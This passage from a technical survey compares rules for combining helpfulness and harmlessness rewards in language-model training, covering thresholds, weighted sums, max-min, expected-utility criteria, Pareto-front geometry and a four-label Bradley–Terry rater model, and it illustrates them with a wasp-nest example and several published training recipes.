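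Harmlessness above the floor counts for nothing, so a response at (4, 10) is no better than B. The formula also doesn't rank responses that miss the floor, and it selects nothing if all of them do. A training method that must score every response therefore needs an extra rule for those that miss the floor, and that rule is easy to get wrong. The thresholded function in Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues' submarine example uses the treasure score if the time score meets the floor and the time score otherwise. This works because time scores are always negative and treasure scores positive. With the wasp scores, the same kind of function would rank a response with a harmlessness of 2, which misses the floor and scores 2, above the refusal C, which meets the floor and scores 0 for helpfulness.

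### How the rules compare

| Rule | Choice among A–D | Ranks every pair | Needs comparable scales | A real-valued function can express it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | A, B and C | No | No | No |
| Weighted sum, equal weights | A and C tie | Yes | Yes, but not a common zero | Yes |
| Max-min | B | Yes | Yes, including the zero | Yes |
| Leximin | B | Yes | Yes, including the zero | Not for continuous scores |
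| Chebyshev distance, equal weights | B | Yes | Yes, but not a common zero | Yes, once the ideal point is fixed |
| Harmlessness first | C | Yes | No | Not for continuous scores |
| Harmlessness at least 3, then helpfulness | B | Only above the floor | No | Yes, with a jump at the floor |

The rules agree on B partly because there are so few responses to choose from. Adding response E, which declines to give instructions but explains how to find a pest controller, makes their results differ again. E scores (3, 10), so it wins under equal weights and under harmlessness first. Max-min, Chebyshev distance and the floor of 3 still select B, the partial advice that carries some risk, because it is one point more helpful. Most people would probably want E. The max-min formula looks reasonable, so a developer can find such cases only by trying a rule on realistic sets of responses.

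### Rules in published training recipes

Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) documents an early rule that switches between two reward models, one for safety ($R_s$) and one for helpfulness ($R_h$), both scoring from 0 to 1:

$$R_c = \begin{cases} R_s & \text{if the prompt has a safety tag or } R_s < 0.15, \\ R_h & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Meta tagged the prompts that might draw out unsafe responses. It then stretched the combined scores near 0 and 1 and standardised them, so that they would balance properly against the KL penalty. Stretching and standardising the scores doesn't change the order of the responses.

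If the wasp question has a safety tag, C wins, because the rule ignores helpfulness on tagged prompts. Without the tag, B wins. On untagged prompts, the rule has the same flaw as the careless floor. If one response has a safety score of 0.14 and another is very safe but has a helpfulness score of 0.05, the first gets 0.14 and the second gets 0.05, so training favours the response that the threshold was meant to catch. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses the threshold flagged were unsafe, but it flagged only 55% of the unsafe responses. When the threshold misses an unsafe response to an untagged prompt, the rule scores that response on helpfulness alone.

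*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) avoids comparing helpfulness and safety within a prompt. Each general query belongs to either a helpfulness dataset or a safety dataset, and its responses receive only the corresponding reward. A trade-off remains because one policy learns from both datasets. The mix of queries presumably substitutes partly for explicit weights.

OpenAI chose multiplication for GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, give each response a helpfulness score $h$ and a safety score $s$, both between 0 and 1, and use the reward

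$$r = h \cdot s.$$

A severe violation has $s = 0$, so its product is zero however helpful it is. A safe but useless response also scores close to zero. The helpfulness score also counts indirect help, such as a well-explained refusal with safe alternatives. With the wasp scores divided by ten, A and C get 0, D gets 0.09, B gets 0.16 and E gets 0.30, so the referral to a pest controller ranks above the risky partial advice. Doubling every helpfulness score would not change the ranking, but adding a constant to every score could, so the scores need meaningful zeros but not common units.

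Yuan and colleagues tested the approach by training two models that differed only in their safety training and comparing them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts drawn from ChatGPT. The new training made responses safer on requests that could serve good or bad purposes, but made little difference to safety on clearly benign or clearly malicious ones. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the product rule, because the new training also used different example answers, which taught the model to offer partial help.

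NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) combines a weighted sum with a floor. The base reward comes from comparisons between responses. The developers add bonuses for short reasoning and for a short final answer, each measured against the other responses to the same prompt and multiplied by 0.5. The response with the shortest reasoning and the one with the shortest answer each get another 0.5 if their own base rewards are at or above the group's 80th percentile. This floor keeps the model from earning the extra bonus with responses that are short but poor. Verbosity fell by 30% during training with no loss of accuracy.

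Measuring length within a group makes the penalty per token vary from prompt to prompt. If the reasoning in one group runs from 900 to 1,100 tokens, using 100 fewer tokens raises the reward by 0.25. If it runs from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens, the same saving raises the reward by about 0.006. The developers intended this, to avoid penalising problems that need long reasoning, but it makes the trade-off between quality and length vary even though the coefficient is fixed at 0.5.

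NVIDIA's later *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a simpler rule for the model that teaches chat skills. The rule replaces an overall score with the mean of the scores on separate criteria and adds a small penalty for long reasoning.

### Does a vector add anything to a single score?

If a developer applies a utility function $u$ to a reward vector $\mathbf{v}$, the system seems to be doing ordinary single-objective learning with $u(\mathbf{v})$ as its reward. Some leading researchers hold that a single reward is enough in general. In an essay for AI alignment researchers, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley recall that Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, responded to a talk they gave in 2015 by saying that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem". *Reward is Enough*, which Sutton wrote with Silver, Singh and Precup, argues that a single reward can represent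 weighted combinations of objectives.

The objection is largely right for Llama 2 and GPT-5. Both recipes turn the scores of each finished response into one number before the learning algorithm uses them, and the algorithm would run the same way if that number came from a single reward model. The vector still matters to whoever designs the rule for turning it into one number.

The objection is weaker when the system keeps the objectives separate for longer. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the agent can learn a vector of estimates for each action and combine them only when it selects an action, so a person can inspect the separate estimates. Hayes and colleagues imagine a robot that breaks a vase. If asked why it did not swerve, an agent with a single reward could report only that swerving had an estimated value 3.451 lower. An agent with separate estimates could report that swerving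 would almost certainly have saved the vase but raised the risk of hitting the family dog by 0.5%. Its owner could then tell whether the robot had misjudged the risk or given it too much weight.

The stage at which a developer combines the scores can also change behaviour. Suppose a two-step task gives harmlessness scores of 0 and 8 under one policy and 4 and 4 under another. If the developer takes the square root of the total, the policies tie. If the developer takes the square root of each step's score and then adds the results, the first policy gets 2.8 and the second gets 4, because a high score on one step no longer fully makes up for a low score on the other.

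Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley offer further arguments against combining the rewards in advance. A weighted sum cannot find some policies, and the right weights for others are hard to find because the relation between weights and behaviour is often irregular. A non-linear rule can find policies that a weighted sum misses, but it delays the feedback. Under a rule with a safety threshold, an agent may meet the threshold early in a task and fall below it later, so the true score is unknown until the end and every earlier step gets zero reward. The delay matters little for a language model that receives one score per response anyway, but it matters more for an agent that takes dozens of steps.

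Hayes and colleagues give most emphasis to changes in human preferences. An agent trained on a single combined reward has to learn a new policy when the reward changes, and it performs poorly in the meantime. With best-of-n, a developer who has stored each response's reward vector can switch from equal weights to a safety floor and immediately choose again. A model fine-tuned under the old rule needs more training, unless it learned in advance to serve several rules. Hayes and colleagues also argue that engineers who tune a single reward decide trade-offs that should be left to the people affected, and do so with limited information, because they see only the policies that their own guesses produce.

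Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley acknowledge that multi-objective learning generally needs more computation, increasingly so as objectives are added, and that its algorithms are less mature. Formally, each approach can be treated as a special case of the other. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) point out in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* that ordinary reinforcement learning is the multi-objective kind with one objective and a utility function that leaves it unchanged. One can just as easily absorb the utility function into a single reward. In practice, the choice depends on whether anyone will need the separate scores after training, either to inspect them or to apply a different rule.

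### Non-linear rules in value-based learning

Keeping rewards as vectors during learning also creates problems that a single reward avoids. In value-based methods such as Q-learning, an agent estimates the average return that follows each action and picks the action with the best estimate. Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues show that applying a non-linear rule to these averages can rank actions wrongly. In their example, the utility is twice the first score minus the product of the other two. One action leads to (7, −1, −5) or (7, −5, −1) with equal probability, and both outcomes have a utility of 9, but their average, (7, −3, −3), has a utility of 5. A second action always gives (8, −3, −3), with a utility of 7. An agent that applies the rule to the averages therefore prefers the second action, even though the first always yields higher utility.

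This example was run 100 times with each of many combinations of settings. All but one of the runs with a learning rate of 0.7 or less ended with the wrong action. Higher learning rates helped because they keep the estimate close to the latest outcome, but they are unlikely to work on harder tasks.

The same failure occurred in a deterministic environment. If two later actions have equal utility but different vectors, an agent that breaks the tie at random averages the vectors, which makes the path leading to them look worse than it is. Breaking ties in a fixed way avoided the wrong policy in almost 30% of all runs but did not eliminate the problem, because the agent's preferred action can also change as its estimates improve. A weighted sum avoids the problem because the average of two vectors with equal utility has that same utility.

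Non-linear rules are also sensitive to estimates that are uniformly too high, a common fault in Q-learning. In the submarine example, adding the same amount to every estimate did not change how a weighted sum ranked the policies, since every policy gained equally. Under a threshold rule, even a small amount caused many wrong choices, and a large amount made almost all of them wrong. For instance, when the floor for time was −13, a policy that scored −14 should have ranked eighth, but adding 2.5 to every estimate raised it above the floor and into first place. Chebyshev distance led to more wrong choices than the weighted sum but fewer than the threshold rule. When the errors differed between policies, the weighted sum also led to wrong choices, but fewer than the threshold rule.

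GRPO mostly avoids the averaging problem when the developer applies the rule to each response's vector before taking the group average, but thresholds are still sensitive to small scoring errors. If a safety reward model scored every response slightly too high, unsafe responses just below Llama 2's cut-off of 0.15 would cross it and earn reward for helpfulness.

Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues propose two remedies for value-based agents. An agent could learn the full distribution of return vectors instead of their average, and apply the rule to each possible outcome. It could also apply the rule at every step to the rewards accumulated so far, and learn from the resulting single number. The second remedy removes the averaging problem, but the agent loses its separate estimates for each objective and can no longer learn policies for several preferences at once.

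## Comparing policies by their average rewards

The wrong rankings in value-based learning come from applying a non-linear rule to averages when the user cares about each separate outcome. Comparing whole policies by their expected reward vectors has the same problem.

The policy that flips a coin between A (10, 0) and C (0, 10) when asked about the wasps' nest has an expected reward vector of (5, 5). This dominates (4, 4), the vector of a policy that always gives the partial advice B, although neither A nor C dominates B.

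An average can hide such extreme responses even if the model never answers at random. A model that always gives dangerous instructions about wasps and always refuses to discuss rat poison could also average (5, 5) over the two prompts.

### Where to apply the utility function

A developer can apply a utility function $u$ to the average vector, or apply it to each response's vector and then take the average. Researchers call the results the scalarised expected return (SER) and the expected scalarised return (ESR), where "scalarised" means turned into a single number:

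$$\text{SER} = u\big(\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]\big), \qquad \text{ESR} = \mathbb{E}\big[u(r(x,y))\big].$$

For an agent that takes several steps, the total return of a run replaces $r(x,y)$. The two criteria can disagree completely about the coin flip:

| Utility function | Coin flip, SER | Coin flip, ESR | Always B, either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, weights of 1/2 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Lower score (max-min) | 5 | 0 | 4 |
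| Product of the scores | 25 | 0 | 16 |

With a weighted sum the criteria always agree, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. With max-min, SER is never below ESR: a response's lower score is no higher than either of its scores, so the average lower score cannot exceed either average. With the product of helpfulness $h$ and safety $s$, the gap is the covariance of the two scores:

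$$\mathbb{E}[hs] = \mathbb{E}[h]\,\mathbb{E}[s] + \mathrm{Cov}(h,s).$$

The covariance is negative when a policy's most helpful responses tend to be its least safe ones. For the coin flip, the covariance is −25, which cancels the product of the averages.

In 2014, Roijers and colleagues knew of no work on multi-objective Markov decision processes that used ESR, and Hayes and colleagues still describe SER as the usual choice in multi-objective reinforcement learning. Language model training often uses ESR without naming it. For GPT-5, OpenAI multiplies the two scores of each response and trains the model to raise the average product, so the coin flip would get zero reward. A developer who later chooses between finished models by their average helpfulness and average safety has switched to SER, perhaps without noticing.

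### Matching the criterion to the harm

Roijers and colleagues recommend SER when the same user runs a policy many times and the returns accumulate, and ESR when each run serves a different user. For example, ESR suits a treatment that each patient undergoes once, because the patient cares about the utility of that one outcome rather than the average over patients.

A harm that occurs in a single conversation therefore calls for ESR. If someone is hurt while following response A, refusing another user does not make up for it. SER suits quantities that add up for a single party, such as the developer's computing bill. The distinction also applies to floors. The coin flip has an average harmlessness of 5, so it passes a floor of 3 on the average, but half its responses fail the same floor when it applies to each response.

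ESR still averages utility across users, so it does not guarantee safety for each one. A policy that gave a perfect (10, 10) answer half the time and the dangerous answer A half the time would have an ESR of 5 under max-min, higher than B's 4. A developer who finds that unacceptable needs a utility function that assigns severe harm a value far below zero, or a separate limit on how often such harm happens.

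Some harms build up over more than one period. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, give the example of workers exposed to a toxic substance, which can injure them in a day at a large dose or over months at small doses. They add a third criterion, which applies the utility function to the reward at every step and sums the results. In their simulation, three workers of different skill share three tasks of different toxicity over a 30-day month. The schedule trained with ESR rotated the workers and kept each worker's monthly exposure near the threshold, though it sometimes exceeded the daily limit. The schedule trained with SER protected the two more skilled workers and assigned the least skilled one to the most dangerous task more often.

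A schedule trained on all three criteria at once exposed that worker even more. Mertens and colleagues take this as a sign that the employer needs more staff or better protection. The outcome also depends on their utility function, which adds up the workers' scores and so lets two safe workers outweigh one who is not. They used a different learning algorithm for each criterion, so the algorithms may explain some of the differences. Similarly, a long conversation with a chatbot can do harm even if no single message in it would.

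### Comparing whole distributions

If users care about each outcome, the Pareto front of average vectors can leave out the best policy. Always giving B is off that front because the coin flip dominates it, but B has the higher ESR under max-min. *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (Röpke, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) gives nearly the same example with two medical treatments and proposes comparing whole distributions of outcomes instead of averages.

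Röpke and colleagues start from first-order stochastic dominance. For any vector $\mathbf{v}$, let $F(\mathbf{v})$ be the probability that a policy's outcome is no higher than $\mathbf{v}$ on any objective. One policy dominates another if its $F$ is at least as low at every $\mathbf{v}$. At (10, 0), $F$ is 1/2 for the coin flip and 0 for B, while at (4, 4) it is 0 for the coin flip and 1 for B. Neither dominates, so B remains a candidate. Röpke and colleagues also require the dominating policy to have a strictly better distribution on at least one objective, taken alone. The policies that are undominated under this definition include the entire Pareto front of averages.

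Even this comparison can discard a policy that someone would want. Röpke and colleagues prove that, with two objectives, the dominating policy has higher expected utility if an extra point on one objective is never worth more when the other is higher. Max-min and the product both violate this condition, since extra helpfulness is worth more in a safe response. For example, the coin flip between A and C dominates, in Röpke and colleagues' sense, a policy that scores (9, 9) half the time and (0, 0) half the time. Yet the lower of the two scores averages 0 for the coin flip and 4.5 for the other policy. Under a stricter test, one policy would dominate another only if their responses can be paired, with matching probabilities, so that the first policy's response weakly dominates the second's in every pair. The first policy then has at least as high an ESR under any utility function that never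 falls when a score rises.

### Agents that need rewards after training

ESR creates another difficulty for agents that take several steps. Standard algorithms rely on the Bellman equation, which splits the value of a decision into the reward now and the best value obtainable later. This split does not hold when the utility function is non-linear. Under max-min, for example, rewards of (4, 0) and (0, 4) each have utility 0, but their sum, (4, 4), has utility 4.

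The right action can therefore depend on what the agent has already received. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) illustrates this with a two-step task. The first step yields (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability, and both outcomes lead to the same state. At the second step, the agent chooses between (4, 0) and (0, 4). An agent that tracks its rewards can choose the one it lacks and finish with (4, 4) every time, for an ESR of 4 under max-min. An agent that sees only the current state chooses wrongly half the time and finishes with (8, 0) or (0, 8), so its ESR is 2.

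The same task is easier under SER. An agent that flips a coin at the second step averages (4, 4) without tracking anything, even though half its runs earn nothing on one objective. More generally, Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proves that if all objectives share the same environment, randomized policies that depend only on the current state can achieve every average that policies with memory can.

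Vamplew and Foale conclude that an agent whose policy depends on its accumulated rewards needs to receive rewards after deployment, even when it is no longer learning. Earlier work had overlooked this requirement. Providing the rewards is easy in a video game but can be expensive for a robot. Engineers may train a robot with thermal cameras and motion sensors that measure the reward, but these may not be available where the robot works.

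A learned reward model could supply predicted rewards instead, but an agent trained on real rewards can perform poorly if it is switched to predicted ones after training. In the example, the model would predict the average, (2, 2), for the first step, so the agent could not tell which reward it still lacks. Vamplew and Foale then add another first action, which leads to a guaranteed total of (3, 3). An agent that observes real rewards should ignore this option and earn 4. An agent trained on real rewards but deployed with predicted ones would earn 2, while an agent trained on predictions from the start would take the guaranteed option and earn 3.

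The requirement does not affect a language model that receives one score at the end of a response, because it has no earlier rewards to track. A coding agent that works for dozens of steps usually has a transcript of its actions and may be able to work out its accumulated rewards from it. It could not do so if the rewards came from hidden tests or human ratings it never sees.

### Why the achievable averages form a convex set

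A set is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. The set of achievable expected reward vectors has this property if policies can be random, and the proof is short. Take two policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ with expected reward vectors $\mathbf{v}_1$ and $\mathbf{v}_2$, and a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Define

$$\pi_\lambda(y \mid x) = \lambda\,\pi_1(y \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_2(y \mid x).$$

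These probabilities are non-negative and add up to 1, so $\pi_\lambda$ is a policy. Its expected reward vector is

$$\sum_y \pi_\lambda(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) = \lambda \mathbf{v}_1 + (1-\lambda)\mathbf{v}_2.$$

Varying $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 gives every point on the segment.

The policy $\pi_\lambda$ is equivalent to flipping a weighted coin once, before the first token, and then following one of the two policies to the end. Averaging the two models' next-token probabilities at every token would give a different policy, which could produce a response that begins as instructions and ends as a refusal. A single model can still reproduce $\pi_\lambda$ by weighting each of the two models' next-token probabilities by $\lambda$ or $1-\lambda$ and by how likely that model was to have written the text so far. Grand-Clément uses the same construction for policies with memory.

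With finitely many possible responses, the achievable set is a polytope, a shape with flat sides and a finite number of corners. Each corner corresponds to a deterministic policy. For the four wasp responses, the set is a triangle with corners at A, C and D, and the Pareto front is the side from A to C. B is Pareto-optimal among the single responses but lies inside the triangle.

Because the achievable set $V$ is convex, every Pareto-optimal expected vector maximises some weighted sum. Let $\mathbf{v}^*$ be a Pareto-optimal vector in $V$, and let $G$ be the set of all vectors that are higher than $\mathbf{v}^*$ on every objective.

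1. $G$ is convex and does not overlap with $V$, since any vector in both would dominate $\mathbf{v}^*$.
2. By the separating hyperplane theorem, a flat boundary separates any two convex sets that do not overlap. So there are weights $\mathbf{w}$, not all zero, with $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{g} \ge \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v}$ for every $\mathbf{g}$ in $G$ and $\mathbf{v}$ in $V$.
3. No weight is negative. If $w_i$ were negative, raising $g_i$ far enough would make $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{g}$ smaller than any given $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v}$.
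4. $G$ contains vectors arbitrarily close to $\mathbf{v}^*$, so $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v}^* \ge \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v}$ for every $\mathbf{v}$ in $V$.

The same argument works if $\mathbf{v}^*$ is only weakly Pareto-optimal, because step 1 needs only that no achievable vector is higher on every objective.

### What the weights leave open

The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but a developer who tries different weights may still not find the policy they want.

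If all weights are positive, any policy that maximises the weighted sum is Pareto-optimal, since a policy that dominated it would have a higher sum. If some weights are zero, the policy may be only weakly Pareto-optimal. For example, when harmlessness has all the weight, the bare refusal C ties with E, which refers the user to a pest controller, even though E dominates C. Grand-Clément proves that positive weights are enough to reach the whole front when the achievable set is a polytope, but they may not be enough when the front is curved. Suppose low KL divergence is one of the objectives. The reference policy is then Pareto-optimal because no other policy has zero divergence, but it generally maximises a weighted sum only when reward has zero weight.

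A second problem is that many policies can be optimal for the same weights. On the side from A to C, equal weights give A, C and every mixture of them the same sum, while any other weights give either A or C alone the highest sum. A developer who trained nine models with helpfulness weights of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 would get C four times, A four times and, at 0.5, an arbitrary point on the front. This is the main objection that Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) make to weighted sums in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* when policies can be random.

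Equal changes in weight can also produce unequal steps along the front. Suppose the model could also give a careful answer that scores (6, 6). This answer has the highest weighted sum when the weight on helpfulness is between 0.4 and 0.6. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.39 changes nothing, but raising it from 0.39 to 0.41 moves the policy from (0, 10) to (6, 6).

With three or more objectives, the front can have edges as well as flat surfaces. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024) argue in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* that methods that sample weights can easily miss the edges. Their algorithm finds one corner with a weighted sum and then moves from corner to corner. This works because the deterministic policies at neighbouring corners almost always differ in only one state. The algorithm has to evaluate every policy that differs from the current one in a single state,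 which is practical only for small problems, whereas in a language model every partial text is a separate state.

In *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, Luo and Pappas (2026) find the same geometry for long-run average costs. They also show that the best policy under a strictly increasing utility function of the averages needs to mix no more deterministic policies than there are objectives. With two objectives, choosing randomly between two policies with the right probabilities is enough, even if the utility function is highly non-linear.

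### When the set is not convex

The convexity proof relies on random policies, which are sometimes unacceptable. Roijers and colleagues doubt that a doctor should flip a coin to choose a treatment, and Hayes and colleagues rule out any reservoir policy with a chance of flooding the town below. If the model must give the same answer to the wasp prompt every time, the only achievable vectors are the four points in the table of responses. B is then on the Pareto front, but no weighted sum selects it.

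Ruling out randomness matters less when rewards are averaged over many prompts. If 1,000 equally likely prompts all offered the same four choices, a deterministic policy could choose A for 500 and C for the other 500, for an average reward of (5, 5). With other splits, its average could come within a hundredth of a point of any vector on the line from A to C.

A neural network of limited capacity can also have a non-convex set, even if it samples its responses. Imagine a network that writes two-token responses but cannot remember its first token, so it chooses the token "a" with the same probability $p$ both times and "c" otherwise. Let "aa" score (10, 0), "cc" score (0, 10), and the two jumbled responses score (0, 0). The expected reward vector is

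$$\big(10p^2,\ 10(1-p)^2\big).$$

At $p = 1/2$ this is (2.5, 2.5), below the (5, 5) that a proper mixture would achieve. None of the vectors dominates another, since raising $p$ always helps one objective and hurts the other. But any weighted sum of the two entries is a U-shaped function of $p$, so its maximum is at $p = 0$ or $p = 1$, and maximizing it never selects a compromise between them. Grand-Clément gives an example, where the two objectives are returns in two different environments, in which the set of achievable vectors is also non-convex for policies without memory but convex for policies with memory.

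### Do weighted sums miss part of the front?

When policies can be random without restriction, the Pareto front of their average rewards has no non-convex parts. Roijers and colleagues pointed out in 2014 that mixing the deterministic policies found by weighted sums is then enough to reach every Pareto-optimal average. Researchers often say that weighted sums cannot find the non-convex parts of a Pareto front, and *gTLO* (2022), which proposes a non-linear method for deep reinforcement learning, calls them incomplete for this reason. That claim is correct for single responses and for deterministic policies on a single prompt, but wrong for the average rewards of unrestricted random policies.

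For a limited network, the claim can be correct but matters less than it seems to. If no weighted sum selects a policy, some random mixture of the network's possible policies scores higher on every objective. Otherwise the policy would be weakly Pareto-optimal in the set of all mixtures, which is convex, and some weighted sum would select it. In the two-token example, the developer could train one network to write "aa" and another to write "cc", and flip a coin for each user. This requires storing a second network but doubles both average scores.

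However, this defence of weighted sums assumes that only average rewards matter. Someone who wants every user to get an acceptable answer has good reason to prefer B to the coin flip, and no weighted sum of the two rewards will train a model to give B. The solution is to apply a non-linear utility function to each response's rewards and train the model to maximise average utility. An optimal policy can then give the highest-utility response every time, without mixing.

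Minimizing Chebyshev distance, the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point, mainly gives the developer better control over where on the front the policy ends up. For example, a mixture of A and C that gives A with probability $p$ averages $(10p,\ 10(1-p))$. If the ideal point is (10, 10), helpfulness has weight $w$ and harmlessness has weight $1-w$, the weighted shortfalls are $10w(1-p)$ and $10(1-w)p$. The larger one is smallest when they are equal, which happens at $p = w$. A helpfulness weight of 0.7 therefore gives (7, 3), whereas maximizing a weighted sum would give (10, 0).

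Qiu and colleagues prove that every Pareto-optimal policy can be found with some choice of positive Chebyshev weights, whether or not policies can be random. Some weights may also give solutions that are only weakly Pareto-optimal. The largest shortfall is harder to optimise because its slope changes abruptly when a different objective becomes the worst. For random policies, Qiu and colleagues give an algorithm that reaches an error of $\varepsilon$ with a number of samples that grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^2$.

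Hairi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, obtain a similar rate for a Chebyshev method that updates a policy using learned value estimates. Their guarantee is weaker because it covers Pareto-stationary policies, where no small change to the parameters improves every objective at once, though a larger change might.

Better control over the averages does not improve individual responses. With a helpfulness weight of 0.7, Chebyshev distance selects a policy that gives dangerous instructions to 70% of the people who ask about the wasps' nest and refuses the rest. If the developer instead applies the same distance to each response, with equal weights, before averaging, the best policy always gives response B.

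## Learning a comparison rule from people

In every example so far, the developer chose the comparison rule. A reward model instead learns from people's choices which responses are better. The usual training method assumes that people can rank every pair of responses.

The Bradley–Terry model gives each response a single score, so it ranks any two responses whose scores differ. A rater who can't decide between a refusal and full instructions for removing a wasps' nest has no way to report this. Developers usually either discard the pair or make the rater choose. Such pairs are common in safety data, as the BeaverTails counts showed.

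Forcing a choice can produce a ranking that no rater holds. Suppose raters compare every pair among A (10, 0), B (4, 4), C (0, 10) and D (3, 3) equally often. They always prefer B to D, and they pick at random in the other five pairs because they can't decide. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are about 0.53 for B, 0 for A and C, and −0.53 for D. The model then predicts that raters choose B over A 63% of the time, although they actually do so half the time. B's lead over A comes entirely from its wins against D, so without D in the data, A, B and C would all have the same score. As *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) notes, Bradley–Terry training produces a ranking equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks candidates by how many comparisons they win in total.

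Discarding the five undecided pairs leaves only the comparison between B and D. The reward model then scores A and C based on what it learned from other prompts, and the developer loses the evidence that raters saw a conflict.

### Preferences that leave some pairs unranked

Economists met this problem long before language models. The expected utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern assumes that a person comparing two options either prefers one or is indifferent. They had doubts about this assumption, which is called the completeness axiom. Aumann found the axiom hard to accept even as a standard for rational choice, and developed a parallel theory without it in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962). Aumann (1964) corrected one of the theorems, which was false as stated but true if a finite number of linear functions define the preferences. Dominance between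 expected reward vectors meets that condition, because each expected reward is a linear function of the response probabilities.

Later work represented incomplete preferences by several utility functions. In a 2002 result by the economist Efe Ok, each option has a vector of the functions' values, and a person prefers one option to another exactly when the first option's vector Pareto-dominates the second's. These values come from the person's preferences and need not match any quality a developer has named. For example, if programs are scored only on whether they compile, run and pass their tests, a single function can reproduce their ranking. Drago, Mussi and Metelli prove in *A Theoretical Perspective on Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback* that constructing the shortest list of functions for a given set of preferences is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently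 in every case.

In *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (2001), Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok extended the idea to lotteries. If a person's preferences satisfy the standard axioms other than completeness, some set of utility functions represents them, and the person prefers one lottery to another when its vector of expected utilities dominates the other's. The choice of functions affects how a policy that flips a coin between A and C compares with one that always gives B. If the set contains only helpfulness and harmlessness, the coin flip is better. If it also contains the lower of the two scores, always giving B does better on that function, so the two policies are incomparable.

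### A rater model with four labels

*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) builds this theory into reward learning. A rater sees two responses, or two runs of an agent, and labels the first as better than the second, worse, equally good or incomparable. Raters may be unable to decide because the question is unclear or because the objectives conflict, and the model covers only the second case. The paper cites experiments in which people put off decisions more often when the options conflicted, and another in which people who could put off a choice chose more consistently than people who had to decide.

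The model assumes that the rater has a hidden score for each of $d$ objectives, and that the probability of each label depends only on the differences between the two responses' scores. It should make the following labels the likeliest:

- "better" when the first response is far ahead on every objective;
- "worse" when it is far behind on every objective;
- "indifferent" when the differences approach zero;
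- "incomparable" when it is far ahead on some objectives and equally far behind on the others.

Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model that meets these conditions has a convex loss. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the rater's label, as a function of the score differences. Convexity is useful because every local minimum of a convex function is a global minimum. The proof assumes that the loss is convex for every label and derives a contradiction. With two objectives, let the first response be ahead by $x$ on helpfulness and behind by $x$ on harmlessness.

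1. At both extremes of $x$, "incomparable" is the likeliest of four labels, so its probability stays above 1/4 and its loss approaches a finite limit. A convex function with finite limits at both ends is constant. "Incomparable" therefore has the same probability $p$ at every $x$.
2. At $x = 0$, "indifferent" must be likelier than $p$, so $p$ is below 1/2. At the extremes, "indifferent" must be less likely than $p$. If its probability had a positive limit at either end, convexity would stop it from being higher at zero than at that end. So it must fall to zero at both ends.
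3. At the extremes, "better" and "worse" then share the remaining $1-p$. Each is less likely than $p$, so each has a probability above $1-2p$, which is positive. By the argument in step 1, both are constant.
4. With three labels constant, the fourth must be too. "Indifferent" then has probability zero everywhere, although it should be the likeliest label at $x = 0$.

The result matters most for simple reward models. A neural network's loss is generally not convex in its parameters even under Bradley–Terry, so developers of language models already work without that guarantee.

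### The multi-objective Bradley–Terry formula

Drago and colleagues propose a formula that meets the four conditions. Let $\delta_i$ be the first response's score minus the second's on objective $i$, and let $\bar\delta$ be the average of these differences. Each label gets a number:

$$h_{\text{better}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \delta_i, \qquad h_{\text{worse}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \delta_i,$$

$$h_{\text{indifferent}} = \alpha, \qquad h_{\text{incomparable}} = \gamma\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i(\delta_i-\bar\delta)^2} + \beta.$$

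The probability of a label is $e^{h}$ for that label divided by the sum of $e^{h}$ over all four. The square root measures how unevenly the differences are spread across objectives. A higher $\gamma$ means the rater is more sensitive to conflict, while $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the general tendency to answer "indifferent" and "incomparable". With one objective and no "incomparable" label, the formula becomes an older version of Bradley–Terry that allows ties. If ties are also removed, it becomes standard Bradley–Terry.

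The table applies the formula to the wasp responses with $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ and $\gamma = 1/2$. Response E, the referral to a pest controller, scores (3, 10).

| Pair | Differences | Better | Worse | Indifferent | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B against D | (1, 1) | 40% | 5% | 40% | 15% |
| E against C | (3, 0) | 43% | 2% | 26% | 28% |
| E against B | (−1, 6) | 45% | 0.3% | 10% | 44% |
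| A against B | (6, −4) | 7% | 1% | 7% | 86% |

The formula only approximates dominance. E dominates C, but the rater still answers "incomparable" 28% of the time because E improves on only one objective. E and B are incomparable, yet "better" is slightly the more likely label because E is one point less helpful than B but six points more harmless. This seems a fair description of how people judge, but the formula adds the differences with equal weight, which brings back an exchange rate between the objectives.

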